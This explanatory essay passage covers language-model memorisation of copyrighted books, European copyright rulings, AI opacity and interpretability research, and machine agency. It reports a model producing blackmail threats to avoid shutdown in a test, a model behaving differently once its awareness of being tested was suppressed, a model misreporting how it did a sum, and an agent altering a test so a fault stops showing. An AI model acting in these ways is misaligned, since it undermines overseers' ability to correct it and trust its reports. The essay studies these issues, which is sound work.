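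Real training data is full of duplicates, and a low average can hide a few works that a model has stored almost completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time giving the model 50 fragments of text and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted anything above 0.1% as extraction. That threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model that assigned 90% probability to each correct fragment would have only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right.

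The table shows how much of a book consists of passages that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
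| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It reproduced only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta had trained it on, but it had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. When Cooper and colleagues prompted it with "Mr. and Mrs. D", it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book. The researchers intervened only to insert chapter headings where the model would otherwise have stopped.

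They also checked that their method didn't find memorisation where there could be none. When they tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained, they extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only famous quotations that appear in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including lines from the King James Bible. These checks make the positive results very convincing for the models they tested, though Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and developers may have changed how they train models since.

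Cooper and colleagues call their method "panning for gold", which aptly describes their own search. But a prospector doesn't need to have some of the gold already to find more, whereas for most books the researchers needed real text from the book to recover more of it. The amount they recovered also depended on how much they supplied. With 50 fragments as a prompt, they could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and with 800, nearly 80%.

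Nobody at Meta seems to have decided that the model should keep *Harry Potter* and discard *Sandman Slim*. Popular books probably appear in many places online, which would make a model more likely to store them, but popularity doesn't fully explain the pattern. Llama 3.1 70B had stored about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size had stored about 4% and 6%.

### Copies in court

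How much of its training data a model stores matters a great deal in copyright cases. In American lawsuits over the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, the plaintiffs called these systems "sophisticated collage tools" and said the models held compressed copies of the training data. LawAI reports that critics of this description instead compare a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture.

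A collage is made entirely of pieces of other people's pictures. Some models do contain some of the works they were trained on. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had recovered about a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion. But it doesn't follow that every output is assembled from such pieces, just as the £6 for three hours wasn't cut from a receipt. The inspector analogy has the opposite problem, because it suggests that nothing is copied. If an inspector's measurements were so complete that anyone could redraw the painting from them, a judge might reasonably call them a copy.

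Two European courts ruled on this within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, users could get large parts of them simply by asking ChatGPT for a song's lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models contain statistical patterns, not texts, and that users are responsible for what they ask for. The court held that a text fixed as numerical probabilities is still a copy, and that GEMA didn't have to show where in the model it was.

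German law allows some copying for text and data mining, so the court also had to decide whether training counts as mining. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied the exception to preparing the training data but not to training the model. This distinction fits the sieve analogy rather well, because preparing the data lets analysts look for patterns in it, whereas a model that has memorised a song retains the song itself.

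Some of ChatGPT's versions mixed the real lyrics with invented lines, mostly near the beginning or end. Neither a sieve nor a machine that only makes things up could have produced this mix. The court found the songs still recognisable. It dismissed a separate claim about the false attribution of altered lyrics, which Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes as based on personality rights.

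The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because the evidence indicated that the training took place outside the UK. It also dropped its claim about the generated images after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question, though Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* doubts that this was the main reason. Getty's remaining argument was that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected it, writing that after training the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of learned patterns (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

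The two courts had different evidence before them, so their rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA could show ChatGPT producing lyrics. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, and argued only that making the weights would have been an infringement if Stability had done it in the UK. The London judgment is therefore weak evidence about what image generators contain, and Carlini's results suggest that its statement is too sweeping as a general description of Stable Diffusion.

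Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company says the court misunderstood how its models work, since they don't store copies that anyone can call up. In December 2025, the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of the infringing copy, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing the following year.

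The Munich court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno, which has said it will appeal. The songs at issue included "Mambo No. 5" and "Daddy Cool". Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that the court treated a stored work as a copy if a simple, open-ended prompt could retrieve it. The judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Such files are smaller than the original because they leave out detail that people are unlikely to miss.

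An MP3 file is a better comparison than the sieve or the collage for a song that a model has memorised. It allows for a copy that is spread through numbers and slightly inexact, and it resembles the definition of memorisation Morris and colleagues use. But an MP3 file always plays the one recording it holds, while a model holds some works almost completely and most hardly at all, and also produces songs that nobody recorded. A judge who applied the comparison to a whole model would be assuming that the model had stored every work in its training data.

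Cooper and colleagues draw a similar lesson for American law. They think a model could count as an infringing version of a book it has largely memorised, but that class actions are a poor way to bring such claims, because a model may have memorised one author's book and not another's. For example, Richard Kadrey was the first named plaintiff in a suit against Meta, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost none of his novel *Sandman Slim*.

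## Opacity: who can see how the machine works

A system is opaque when a person can't tell how or why it produced its output. The Munich court didn't make GEMA show where in OpenAI's models the song lyrics were. This helped GEMA, because probably nobody could have shown it, including the engineers who trained the models. People who think opacity matters little often point out that most drivers get to work without knowing what a fuel injector does. How good this argument is depends on why nobody can see how the machine works.

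### Three reasons for not knowing

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, separated three kinds of opacity that people tend to run together:

- Secrecy: a company or government hides how its system works, perhaps to keep competitors from copying it or spammers from learning how to beat it.
- Lack of training: the workings are open to view, but reading code is a specialist skill that most people don't have.
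- Mismatch of scale: the system combines so many quantities at once, in ways that suit the mathematics, that its computation doesn't fit the way people reason. An expert with full access has this problem too.

Suppose a spam filter gives a message 2 points for the word "free", 1.5 for "click" and minus 1 for "invoice", and blocks anything above 2. A message with "free" and "click" scores 3.5, and anyone can say why the filter blocked it. Now suppose the filter has points for 10,000 words, and a message contains 300 of them, each worth less than 0.1 either way. The message scores 2.5. Deleting any one word would leave the score above 2.4, so no single word caused the block. The list of 300 numbers explains the decision correctly and completely, but nobody can use it. In a large language model, the effect of a word also depends on the words around it, so there is no fixed list of points.

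Machine learning models are opaque partly because nothing in training ensures that a model's work is divided in a way that people can follow. Size alone doesn't explain the problem. An ordinary program can run to millions of lines that no one person has read, but programmers can usually understand it one part at a time because other programmers divided it into parts.

The older machines differ a good deal when sorted by Burrell's kinds:

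| Machine | Main source of opacity | What removed it, or could |
|---|---|---|
| Sieve | None | Looking |
| The Turk | Secrecy | Two boys who saw the operator climb out |
| Vaucanson's duck | Secrecy about the digestion | A look at where the grain went |
| The writing boy | Lack of training | A clockmaker and an open back |
| Early car | Lack of training | A mechanic |
| Large language model | All three | Disclosure and training help in part, and research on the mismatch of scale is unfinished |

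None of the historical machines has a mismatch of scale. The writing boy has many parts, but each cam does one job, so a patient clockmaker can follow them one by one. People who explain AI by comparing it to one of these machines therefore tend to suggest a remedy that worked on the machine. Someone who thinks of the Turk will want to force the box open. A court can do something similar under the European Union's product liability directive by ordering a company to disclose evidence, but if the evidence is several billion weights, disclosure will end the secrecy without showing the judge why the system failed.

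### What drivers don't need to know

The argument from the car, written out, goes like this:

1. Drivers don't understand engines.
2. They use cars well enough anyway.
3. People who use AI don't understand it either.
4. So they can use it well enough too.

The analogy is a good reply to someone who thinks people should study mathematics before using a chatbot. But people also use it to answer the worry that developers themselves can't explain what a system does, and in that case it depends on an unstated premise.

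A driver can safely ignore how the engine works because other people understand it. Engineers designed it and know what each part is for, inspectors test it, and a mechanic can usually find the cause of an odd noise. The analogy with driving therefore depends on the unstated premise that somebody understands the machine.

Companies that make language models have said they don't fully understand how the models work. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a research summary from Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, says that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", and that the company doesn't understand how models do most of what they do. Developers do understand the training procedure, which they wrote, so their position is similar to that of a mechanic who knows how the factory works but not what the carburettor is for.

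That would finish the argument if cars had always had someone who understood them. Their history is messier.

### The chauffeur problem

Early cars broke down often, and few of the rich people who bought them could fix them, so many owners hired a chauffeur who was also a mechanic. The historian Kevin Borg describes this arrangement in *Auto Mechanics* (2007). Owners didn't have to understand their cars, but relying on chauffeurs gave those chauffeurs power over them. Some chauffeurs took the car out for their own amusement, and some collected commissions from garages on repairs and supplies. An owner who couldn't tell a worn bearing from a sound one had no good way to object. Motorists complained about this so much that it became known as "the chauffeur problem".

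Cars later became more reliable, and a repair trade developed in which owners could shop around. The missing premise held for ordinary breakdowns, since somebody could find the fault. But owners also needed a way to check what the mechanic told them, and that took years to arrange.

People who use AI today depend on developers much as those owners depended on chauffeurs. When a chatbot misbehaves, outsiders can only partly check the company's account of what went wrong and whether it has been fixed. AI users are in a worse position than the car owners, though, because the developer may not know the cause either. A chauffeur could take a carburettor apart and find the dirt, but a developer who hears that a chatbot has invented a court case can retrain the model, connect it to a search engine and measure whether inventions become rarer without finding out what produced that one.

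### Engine knock

People also repaired things without understanding the fault long before machine learning. In the 1910s, car engines suffered from knock, a sharp pinging that wasted fuel and could damage the engine. Knock limited how far engineers could compress the mixture of fuel and air, and so how much power they could get from a given amount of petrol. Charles Kettering, who later ran research at General Motors, assigned Thomas Midgley to work on the problem.

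Midgley and his colleagues guessed that fuel dyed red might absorb heat better and vaporise sooner. Midgley had no suitable dye in 1916, so he used iodine, and the knocking stopped. Proper red dyes then did nothing, so the guess was wrong, though it had led him to something that worked. His team then tried one compound after another, guided partly by a pattern they had noticed in the periodic table. In December 1921 they found that a very small amount of tetraethyl lead suppressed knock extremely well. Nobody could yet explain the chemistry, and scientists were still working on it decades later, after millions of people had driven on leaded petrol.

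The premise that somebody understands the machine is too strong even for cars. Engineers knew what the pistons and valves did but had only a rough idea of what happened in the burning fuel. A weaker premise fits the history better, that somebody can tell when the machine is failing and can test whether a remedy works.

Knock met this condition very well because anyone could hear it. In 1926 the chemist Graham Edgar proposed the scale behind today's octane numbers, which compares a fuel in a test engine with mixtures of two pure liquids. A fuel rated 90 knocks like a mixture of 90% isooctane and 10% heptane. Nobody needs a theory of combustion to use it, and a fuel that passes in the test engine will probably perform acceptably in similar engines on the road.

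AI developers also test what they can't explain, and a defender of the car argument can reasonably say that testing is enough. If a model answers a large and varied set of questions well, its users may not need to know how. This is fairly convincing when the test questions resemble the ones people will ask and bad answers are easy to spot. It is much less convincing when neither is true, because people's questions to a chatbot vary far more than the behaviour of petrol in a cylinder, and a false answer gives no warning like the noise of a faulty engine.

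Leaded petrol also shows the limits of relying on testing alone. A test for engine knock couldn't detect harm to people who breathed the exhaust. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and five workers died after exposure at a New Jersey refinery in 1924. Leaded petrol stayed on sale anyway, and the United States didn't finish removing lead from petrol for road vehicles until 1996. A better understanding of how the engine worked would have done little to prevent this.

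### Alchemy and streetlights

Machine learning researchers have also argued about how much they need to understand their own methods. In December 2017, at NIPS, the field's main conference, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award with Ben Recht for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In his speech, Rahimi attacked how the field had come to work. *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017), a forum post by someone who had watched the speech, records him complaining of "brittle optimization techniques" applied to mathematical surfaces that nobody understood. He said people liked to call machine learning the new electricity, and he offered a different analogy, saying it had become alchemy.

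Rahimi meant the comparison with alchemy as a criticism, and it is partly accurate. Alchemists had procedures that worked, but they didn't know why. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) notes that they apparently made many important practical discoveries. But they also hoped to turn base metals into gold, which no chemical procedure can do, whereas image recognition and translation were already working when Rahimi spoke. The move from alchemy to chemistry was also less tidy than Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) suggests. It describes people gradually giving up alchemy after pioneers like Isaac Newton brought in physics and chemistry, but Newton himself spent decades on alchemy. The comparison also gives no basis for predicting how soon a theory of learning will come.

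In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the charge of alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that understanding is good, but so is inventing new methods, and that in the history of technology, working devices had almost always come before the theory behind them. He compared using only methods with a known theory to looking for lost keys under a streetlight.

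The history of engine knock supports LeCun, since Midgley would have had to wait a long time for a chemistry of combustion. But neither this history nor that of the steam engine guarantees that a theory of learning will follow.

Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* usefully shifted the dispute from theory to pedagogy. "Math for math's sake won't help," he wrote. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let researchers pass on what they knew. He suggested that LeCun was good at building models because he had run more experiments than almost anyone, while a newcomer saw something that looked like magic. In this account, LeCun resembles the chauffeur, whose skill is real but hard for anyone else to learn or check.

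One of Rahimi's examples in the talk was batch normalisation, a widely used way to speed up training by rescaling numbers inside the model. Its inventors had said it worked by reducing a particular kind of instability. The year after the talk, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues deliberately put that instability back and found that models with batch normalisation still trained quickly. As with Midgley's red dye, the technique worked but the first explanation of it was probably wrong.

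Windows on Theory offers a different precedent, cryptography before it had mathematical foundations, which its author compares with alchemy when teaching. I think this is closer to the worrying cases than the steam engine is. Everyone can see when a boiler fails, but a broken cipher still produces what looks like gibberish, so the people who rely on it may not find out for years. People long called the Vigenère cipher indecipherable, and when Charles Babbage worked out how to break it in the 1850s, he didn't publish his method.

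### Has this happened before?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a much stronger claim than Rahimi did. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he writes that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own AI systems work, and that they are right to be, because this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

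Taken literally, that claim is wrong. Tetraethyl lead is one counterexample, and medicine has better ones. Doctors began using ether as an anaesthetic in the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics work. Bayer sold aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Amodei partly concedes the point in a footnote that lists systems people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain.

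None of the systems on his list is a machine that somebody sells, though, and there is a narrower claim that survives. With aspirin, chemists knew the molecule, and the mystery lay in the body, which nobody had made and which they could look into only with difficulty. With a language model, the mystery lies in the product. Its developer holds every weight, can copy the whole thing, stop it at any step, change one number and run it again. I can't think of an earlier machine that gave its makers such complete access and so little explanation. Turing expected something like it when he wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often be ignorant of its insides, so it may be new without being a surprise. (Amodei also says that such systems are grown more than they are built, which is a separate comparison.)

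Society has a lot of experience depending on things nobody fully understands, much of it from regulating medicines by trial, but the broad version of the claim suggests it has none. The narrow version gives a reason for hope, since full access to a model's internals makes research much easier than it was on aspirin.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that not knowing how models work already causes practical problems. Developers can't rule out harmful behaviour they can't predict, and lenders can't use a model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. He wants something like an MRI scan for models, and set Anthropic the goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He says openly that the company hopes to sell interpretability as an advantage over its competitors.

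### What the companies do know

In *The Black Box Myth*, the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2025) thinks talk of mystery suits the industry. He accepts that Amodei is describing a real research problem, since nobody has precise control over the connections inside a model. But he argues that people who hear "black box" imagine that nothing is known, when developers know how a language model works in general and know much more that they choose not to publish.

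Salvaggio lists what companies could disclose: the training data, the criteria for selecting it, the system prompt, and any changes they make to what users type or to the model's replies. Elon Musk had promised that the chatbot Grok would seek the truth about the universe, but according to Salvaggio, its main innovation was a line in its system prompt that told it to give "truthful and based insights". Anyone who saw that line could understand it immediately. Similarly, Google hides the prompt Gmail uses to draft emails, so Pete Koomen had to guess at it.

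In Burrell's terms, Salvaggio objects that companies use the mismatch of scale as cover for secrecy. "That's not a black box," he writes of undisclosed rules. "It's just a policy decision." He is right that the two problems need different remedies and that secrecy can be remedied without research. An applicant turned down by a bank would have part of the explanation if she learned which data the bank used.

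Salvaggio is less convincing about how much the general account explains. He says that a model responds to text by generating similar text and that "we know how that part works". His main example is a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, playing an office assistant, read that an engineer was going to shut it down and was having an affair. It produced a blackmail threat in 84% of runs. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising because the prompt had set up exactly that story. He may be right, but Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never made the threat in a very similar scenario. His explanation would fit that result equally well, so it doesn't help a tester predict what the next model will do.

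### Inside an addition

Interpretability researchers try to work out from a trained system's internals how it produces its outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

A model's individual numbers are hard to interpret because each is used for many unrelated purposes. The researchers therefore trained a second, more readable model to imitate parts of the first. The second model uses 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They then tested the resulting hypothesis on the original model by suppressing or swapping features to see whether the output changed as predicted.

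When researchers gave the model 36 + 59, they found that it used two parallel routes. One estimates the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits. It has the equivalent of a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. It takes both routes to get the answer. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the total is somewhere from 88 to 97, it must be 95.

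The researchers then asked the model how it had done the sum. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is how schoolchildren do it, but it doesn't match what the researchers had found. They think this is because the model learned to add by being trained to get sums right, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written.

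Salvaggio quotes a reassurance from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that nobody understands a person's brain neuron by neuron either, yet we can ask the person to explain. In the addition case, the explanation was clear and plausible but false. People also give mistaken accounts of their own reasoning, so Altman's comparison may be fair. But it isn't much comfort, because users can't find out how a chatbot reached an answer just by asking it.

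The model used the last-digit table in unexpected places, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it predicted the publication year. Volume 36 belongs to 1995 (1959 + 36), so the correct year ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the "6 and 9" feature with one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. No one had told the model that volume numbers and years are related by addition. This result is much better evidence than a label on a diagram, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the effect they expected.

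Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what was happening in the model. The cases they published are the successes. Their readable model is also an imperfect copy of the original, so some of the computation appears only as an error term that nobody can interpret. A mechanic who could only partly diagnose one car in four would get little work, but would still be useful if there were no other mechanics.

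### The words a model doesn't write

More recently, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something more general than the steps behind one answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes their tool, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

A language model processes text in stages called layers, and at each one it holds a long list of numbers, its internal state. The researchers calculated how a small change in the state at a given layer would affect the state at the last layer, where the model's next word comes from. One prompt would show only what the state was doing in that prompt, so they averaged over a thousand:

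effect of a layer = average of (change in final state / change in that layer's state)

They can then take the state at any moment, multiply it by this average effect, and convert the result into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the state that these words account for.

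The words the lens shows often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and partway through the layers the lens shows "spider". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. A single edit, swapping "France" for "China", changed the capital, language, continent and currency that the model gave.

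The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the numbers that make up the model's internal state. This figure measures a share of activity, not how much of the model's behavior researchers can explain, and a small share of activity can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by splitting the model's pattern for a concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of it, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to change which one it named. Using the J-space part, they got the new item into the model's top five candidates in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the rest at the same strength.

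They also removed the most active contents of the J-space. The model still wrote fluently, and it answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming verse than a much smaller intact model. So the lens gives some insight into multi-step reasoning but rather little into the ordinary fluency that makes up most of what people see. Neither this study nor the one on addition gives a percentage of behaviour explained, and it isn't clear how anyone would calculate one.

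In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which it had never done otherwise. Someone who had read only its replies would have missed this failure, which the lens helped to find, and would have rated the model safer than it was.

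Each of the lens's patterns corresponds to a single word or fragment, so an idea without a one-word name may not show up properly. The lens lists words without showing how they are related, some lists make no sense to the researchers, and in roughly the first third of the layers the output is mostly noise. The researchers also can't say in advance which tasks will involve the J-space. A harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might run without it, as ordinary grammar does. Partly for this reason, they don't claim that watching the J-space would be enough to catch a misbehaving model. The method is still well short of the goal Amodei set for 2027.

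Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic released code for the method, and *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on a model with public weights. But outsiders can't repeat the main experiments on Claude, because Anthropic keeps its weights private. Anyone who wants to know what happens inside the models that most people use still has to ask the companies that run them.

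## Agency: what it means for a machine to act

A model that nobody can see into is more worrying when it can send emails or run code than when it only answers questions. Many models now do such things, and people disagree about whether this counts as acting. Comparing AI to a hammer implies that a person does the work and the machine only helps, while comparing it to an animal implies that it may do things nobody told it to do. The word "agency" has at least four meanings, and a machine can have agency in one sense and lack it in another, though people who make either comparison may talk about it as one thing.

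### Four senses of agency

- *Self-movement*: the machine carries on without someone driving each step.
- *Choice of means*: someone sets the end, and the machine compares ways of reaching it and picks one.
- *Open-ended pursuit*: when the machine meets obstacles that nobody foresaw, it finds ways round them and keeps working towards the end.
- *Answerability*: other people can fairly expect it to explain what it did, make up for it or accept a punishment.

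The Jaquet-Droz family's clockwork boy has only self-movement. If someone takes away its paper, its arm keeps writing in the air. A thermostat does slightly more, though it looks much less like a person. It measures the temperature and turns the heating on when the room gets too cold, so the heating runs longer if someone opens a window. But it can only switch the heating on or off, so if the boiler breaks, it keeps sending the same signal until someone repairs the boiler. Cruise control is similar. It opens the throttle on a hill to hold the car at 60 mph, whether or not the road ahead is safe.

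A chess program compares many moves and picks one, so it chooses the means of winning. It can handle replies its programmers never imagined, but it can choose only among legal moves, so it will never try to win by distracting its opponent.

A software agent has a much wider choice. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) distinguishes a language model from the extensions that turn it into something like an agent. The model by itself only produces text. In an agent, another program runs some of that text as commands and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. Suppose a developer leaves an agent to fix a fault overnight and the testing tool it needs is missing. The agent might choose an option nobody listed, such as installing another tool, writing its own or, against the developer's wishes, changing the test so that the fault no longer shows up.

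| Machine | Self-movement | Choice of means | Open-ended pursuit | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwork boy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Car on cruise control | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Only on the board | No |
| Software agent in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Often | No |

A machine can do something its owner would have forbidden without setting its own goals, though some philosophers would not call it an agent unless it set them.

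### Wiener and Samuel

Two computing pioneers argued about this in *Science* in 1960. One was Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) explains that in cybernetics, a person's intentional movement is not essentially different from that of a torpedo following its target. Both use information about results to correct their course.

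Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. He noted that people often take this to mean that they can always step in and change what the machine does. His own argument was roughly this:

1. A learning machine can find strategies that its maker didn't foresee.
2. It can act faster than people can work out what it is doing.
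3. The purpose people give it may differ from the purpose they really have.
4. So it may do something nobody wanted before anyone can stop it.

His evidence for the first step came from programs that played checkers, which Arthur Samuel had pioneered at IBM. A simple program scores each possible move with a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. A learning program also reviews past games to find the weights that best separate wins from losses.

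For example, one move might gain a piece but lose three points of mobility, while another only adds two points of mobility. If a piece has a weight of 10 and mobility a weight of 1, the first move scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the second scores 2, so the program takes the piece. If the program then lowers the weight of a piece to 4 based on past games, the first move scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the program plays the second.

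Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such checkers programs were clearly better than the people who had programmed them. A programmer who loses to his own program can't have written its play into it from his own knowledge of the game. Wiener also said that these machines escape the fully effective control of their makers, but checkers gives little support to that claim. Samuel's program played to win because he had set it that aim, and he could switch it off between any two moves.

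Wiener illustrated the second step with a driver who sees a wall too late to brake. In a slower example of his, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, and unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The danger depends on how quickly harm builds up compared with how often somebody checks, so a slow machine that nobody watches can be as dangerous as a fast one.

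On the third step, Wiener warned people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games and won on points even though the nation did not survive. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalls a real but much less serious example, a boat-racing game that he and his colleagues at OpenAI wrote about in 2016. They wanted a program to race the boat well but rewarded it for points, so instead of finishing the race, it drove the boat through the same high-score barrel over and over, hitting walls and setting the boat on fire.

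Samuel replied to Wiener that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that hasn't been put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

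Samuel may well have been right that his program had no will, but none of Wiener's four steps requires one. Wiener had written in an earlier paper that the dangers of machines don't come from "an independent will" but from our own stupidities and shortcomings. Samuel (1981) quoted this in draft comments on that paper and wrote that the conclusion was still valid. So the two men agreed more than their exchange in *Science* suggests.

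Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that hasn't been put in, except through malfunction, resembles Ada Lovelace's objection. Burck (1964) made a similar claim in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, published in Fortune magazine, writing that a computer's conclusions follow logically from its data and program. This is true of the checkers program, but people don't foresee everything that follows from what they write, and Samuel's exception doesn't cover everything they miss. Wiener reported that checkers programs were clumsy at finishing off a game they had nearly won, because most of them used the same strategy throughout. The programmers hadn't intended this clumsiness, and it wasn't a malfunction.

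Samuel's reply therefore depends on what he meant by subsidiary intentions. If he meant everything that the programmer's rules lead to, his claim is true but not reassuring, because it counts driving in circles as a subsidiary intention of researchers who wanted the boat to finish the race. If he meant only what a programmer could reasonably have foreseen, the claim would be reassuring, but the boat's behavior contradicts it.

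Even if a machine never produced anything new, people might still be unable to stop it in time, as happened with the bottle factory, which did exactly what its owner had ordered.

### Goals without a mind

Samuel put "intentions" in quotation marks, which is reasonable, but people still need some way to describe what the boat was doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered one. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances:

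- In the *physical stance*, people predict from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics, as when a dropped stone falls.
- In the *design stance*, they assume it will work as its maker planned. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven without knowing anything about its circuits.
- In the *intentional stance*, they treat it as having a goal and some information, and ask what it would be sensible to do.

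A person playing against a chess program can't use the physical stance, because nobody can follow the electrical currents fast enough. Knowing the design doesn't help much either, since even the programmer would have to run the program to find out its next move. But a good player can often guess the move by assuming that the program "wants" to protect its queen.

Describing something in terms of goals isn't always useful. Dennett pointed out that someone could describe a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, but that this predicts nothing we didn't already know. Similarly, saying that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees adds very little to saying that it switches the heating on below 20.

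A software agent has several ways to reach the same result. If its usual tool is missing, an observer can't predict what it will do from its past behavior alone. But an observer who knows that its goal is to make a test pass can predict that it will look for another way, and may even guess that it will change the test. Blocking one route and seeing whether the agent finds another is a way to check the prediction. If it does, the word "goal" has helped predict its behavior, whatever is or isn't going on in the agent's mind.

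Dennett went further, holding that if people can reliably predict a system's behaviour in this way, it really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. Readers can use his method without accepting this claim. *Digital Dogs in Hats* (Minton, 2026), a blog post on language models, uses the method to assume agency in AI without treating AI as human.

The blogger Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, wants people to treat these systems as human-like because he thinks this helps people predict their behaviour much better. He notes that models learn from human writing and that developers deliberately train them to have a personality. His argument is probably stronger for what an agent writes than for how it works. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, it described the method a person would use, which was not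 the method it had used.

### Clark's creature

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that people underestimate AI when they compare it with ordinary machines. In April 2025, commenting on a Google DeepMind paper that discussed comparable risks from AI, he imagined Ford warning that one of its cars "might decide to just start running over crowds of people" and calling this a long-term research challenge (quoted in Willison, 2025). The comparison is funny because ordinary cars don't choose how to reach a goal, so Ford would have no reason to issue such a warning.

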